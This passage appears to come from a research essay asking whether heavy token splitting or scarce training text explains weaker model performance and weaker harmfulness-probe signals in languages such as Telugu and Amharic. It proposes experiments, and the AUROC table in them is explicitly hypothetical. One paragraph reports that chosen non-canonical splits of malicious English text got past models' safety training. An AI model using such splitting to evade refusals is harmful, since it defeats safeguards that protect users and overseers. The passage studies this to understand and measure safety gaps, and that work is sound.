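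Scarce text isn't always the reason for splitting either. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* describes an experiment that varied only the share of Nepali in a tokenizer's training text, with the vocabulary fixed at 65,536 tokens. Under the common rule that cuts words at vowel signs, adding Nepali barely changed the number of tokens per word, because the rule was the limit. Correcting such a rule would reduce splitting without adding text, which makes Indian scripts useful for testing whether splitting or scarce training data is the cause.

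The cleanest test so far is by Foroutan and colleagues. Their parity-aware tokenizer finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content and makes the merge that helps that language most. This reduced inequality between languages from 0.064 to 0.007, on a measure where 0 means every language needs the same number of tokens.

They then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of the same dataset, some with standard tokenizers and some with a hybrid tokenizer that makes half its merges in the usual way. With the hybrid, average accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, but most changes were smaller than the margin of error. Telugu rose from 32.7% to 33.5%.

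This shows that more equal tokenization needn't harm a model, but it is weak evidence that splitting doesn't matter. Guessing would score 30% on the Telugu tests, and the standard error was 2.6 points, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. The evaluation covered reading comprehension, reasoning and knowledge, not refusals or harmfulness probes.

Developers can also add tokens to an existing vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a change that reduced Telugu from 3.96 to 2.37 tokens per word and the average of eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. These figures measure only efficiency. A new token starts without a trained vector, so developers normally train the model on more text in the language after adding tokens. If a probe then improved, the cause might be the extra text rather than the reduced splitting.

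Models that read raw bytes have no learned vocabulary, but scripts still differ in how many bytes they need. Some newer designs group bytes into larger units based on how predictable the bytes are. Foroutan and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether this grouping is fair across languages. Nobody appears to have compared harmfulness signals across scripts in either kind of model.

### The same text with different splits

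A simpler intervention changes how the text is split but keeps the model and the text the same. Most words can be spelled with several sequences of tokens, but a tokenizer always chooses the same one. A researcher can give the model a different sequence, such as "ad" and "vanced" instead of "advanced". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) finds that language models are fairly robust to such changes.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six sets of questions. It split each prompt either at random or into single characters. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a share of the original score.

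| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Every comparison kept the wording, language and training text the same, so the change in splitting must have caused the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell more in languages that the tokenizer already split more heavily. This is the best evidence that splitting can make a model understand a prompt less well.

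The experiment combines the effect of more pieces with the effect of unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't show that the usual splitting of Telugu does the same damage. The models had almost never seen the new splits in training, whereas a model that reads Telugu in small pieces has always read it that way. Ghosh and Jyothi found that brief extra training on varied splits reduced the losses, and that training on English alone helped in other languages too, so unfamiliarity must account for part of the effect.

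The main comparison also leaves out Telugu, Tamil, Bengali and six other languages because Qwen already splits them almost into single characters, leaving little room to split them further. The method can only add splits, so it can't show what would happen if Telugu were split into fewer pieces.

Ghosh and Jyothi measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not safety readings, but they cite Geh and colleagues (2025), who searched for unusual splits of malicious English text and found some that got past models' safety training. Splitting alone can therefore prevent a refusal, at least when an attacker chooses the split. A tokenizer's normal splits aren't chosen to cause failure, so this finding doesn't show how often they would prevent one.

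### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would vary the splitting and the amount of training text independently. Researchers could train four versions of a model, one for each combination of tokenizer (standard or parity-aware) and amount of Amharic text (small or large). Everything else would stay the same, including the English-only safety training. The table gives hypothetical AUROCs for an English-trained probe on Amharic look-alike prompts.

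| Amharic text | Tokenizer | If only splitting matters | If only scarcity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small amount | Standard | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Small amount | Parity-aware | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Large amount | Standard | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Large amount | Parity-aware | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If both matter, the results would fall between these patterns. For example, the parity-aware tokenizer might help a lot when there is little training text but hardly at all when there is plenty. That would mean a model can learn to handle splitting if it sees enough examples.

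The researchers would have to measure the Amharic text in bytes or documents, not tokens. If they fixed the number of tokens, the model with the standard tokenizer would be trained on less Amharic, and the effects of scarcity and splitting would again be mixed. They would also need a second probe trained on Amharic, to show whether the model itself separates the prompts. They should test both probes on several layers, since heavy splitting may only make the signal appear in later layers.

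Training four capable models from scratch would be expensive, and small ones may understand too little Amharic for the test to work. It would be cheaper to train two copies of one open model on the same additional Amharic text, adding Amharic tokens to the vocabulary of only one. Balani and Panda propose adding tokens and then repeating their probe test, but don't mention a second copy. Without a second copy for comparison, an improvement could come from the additional text rather than the new tokens.

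An even easier test would use English, since no model is short of English training data. Researchers could split harmful English prompts and their harmless look-alikes into single characters and see whether a probe's AUROC falls. They could then train the model on text split this way until its ordinary accuracy recovers, fit a new probe and measure AUROC again. Scarce training data couldn't explain any remaining loss.
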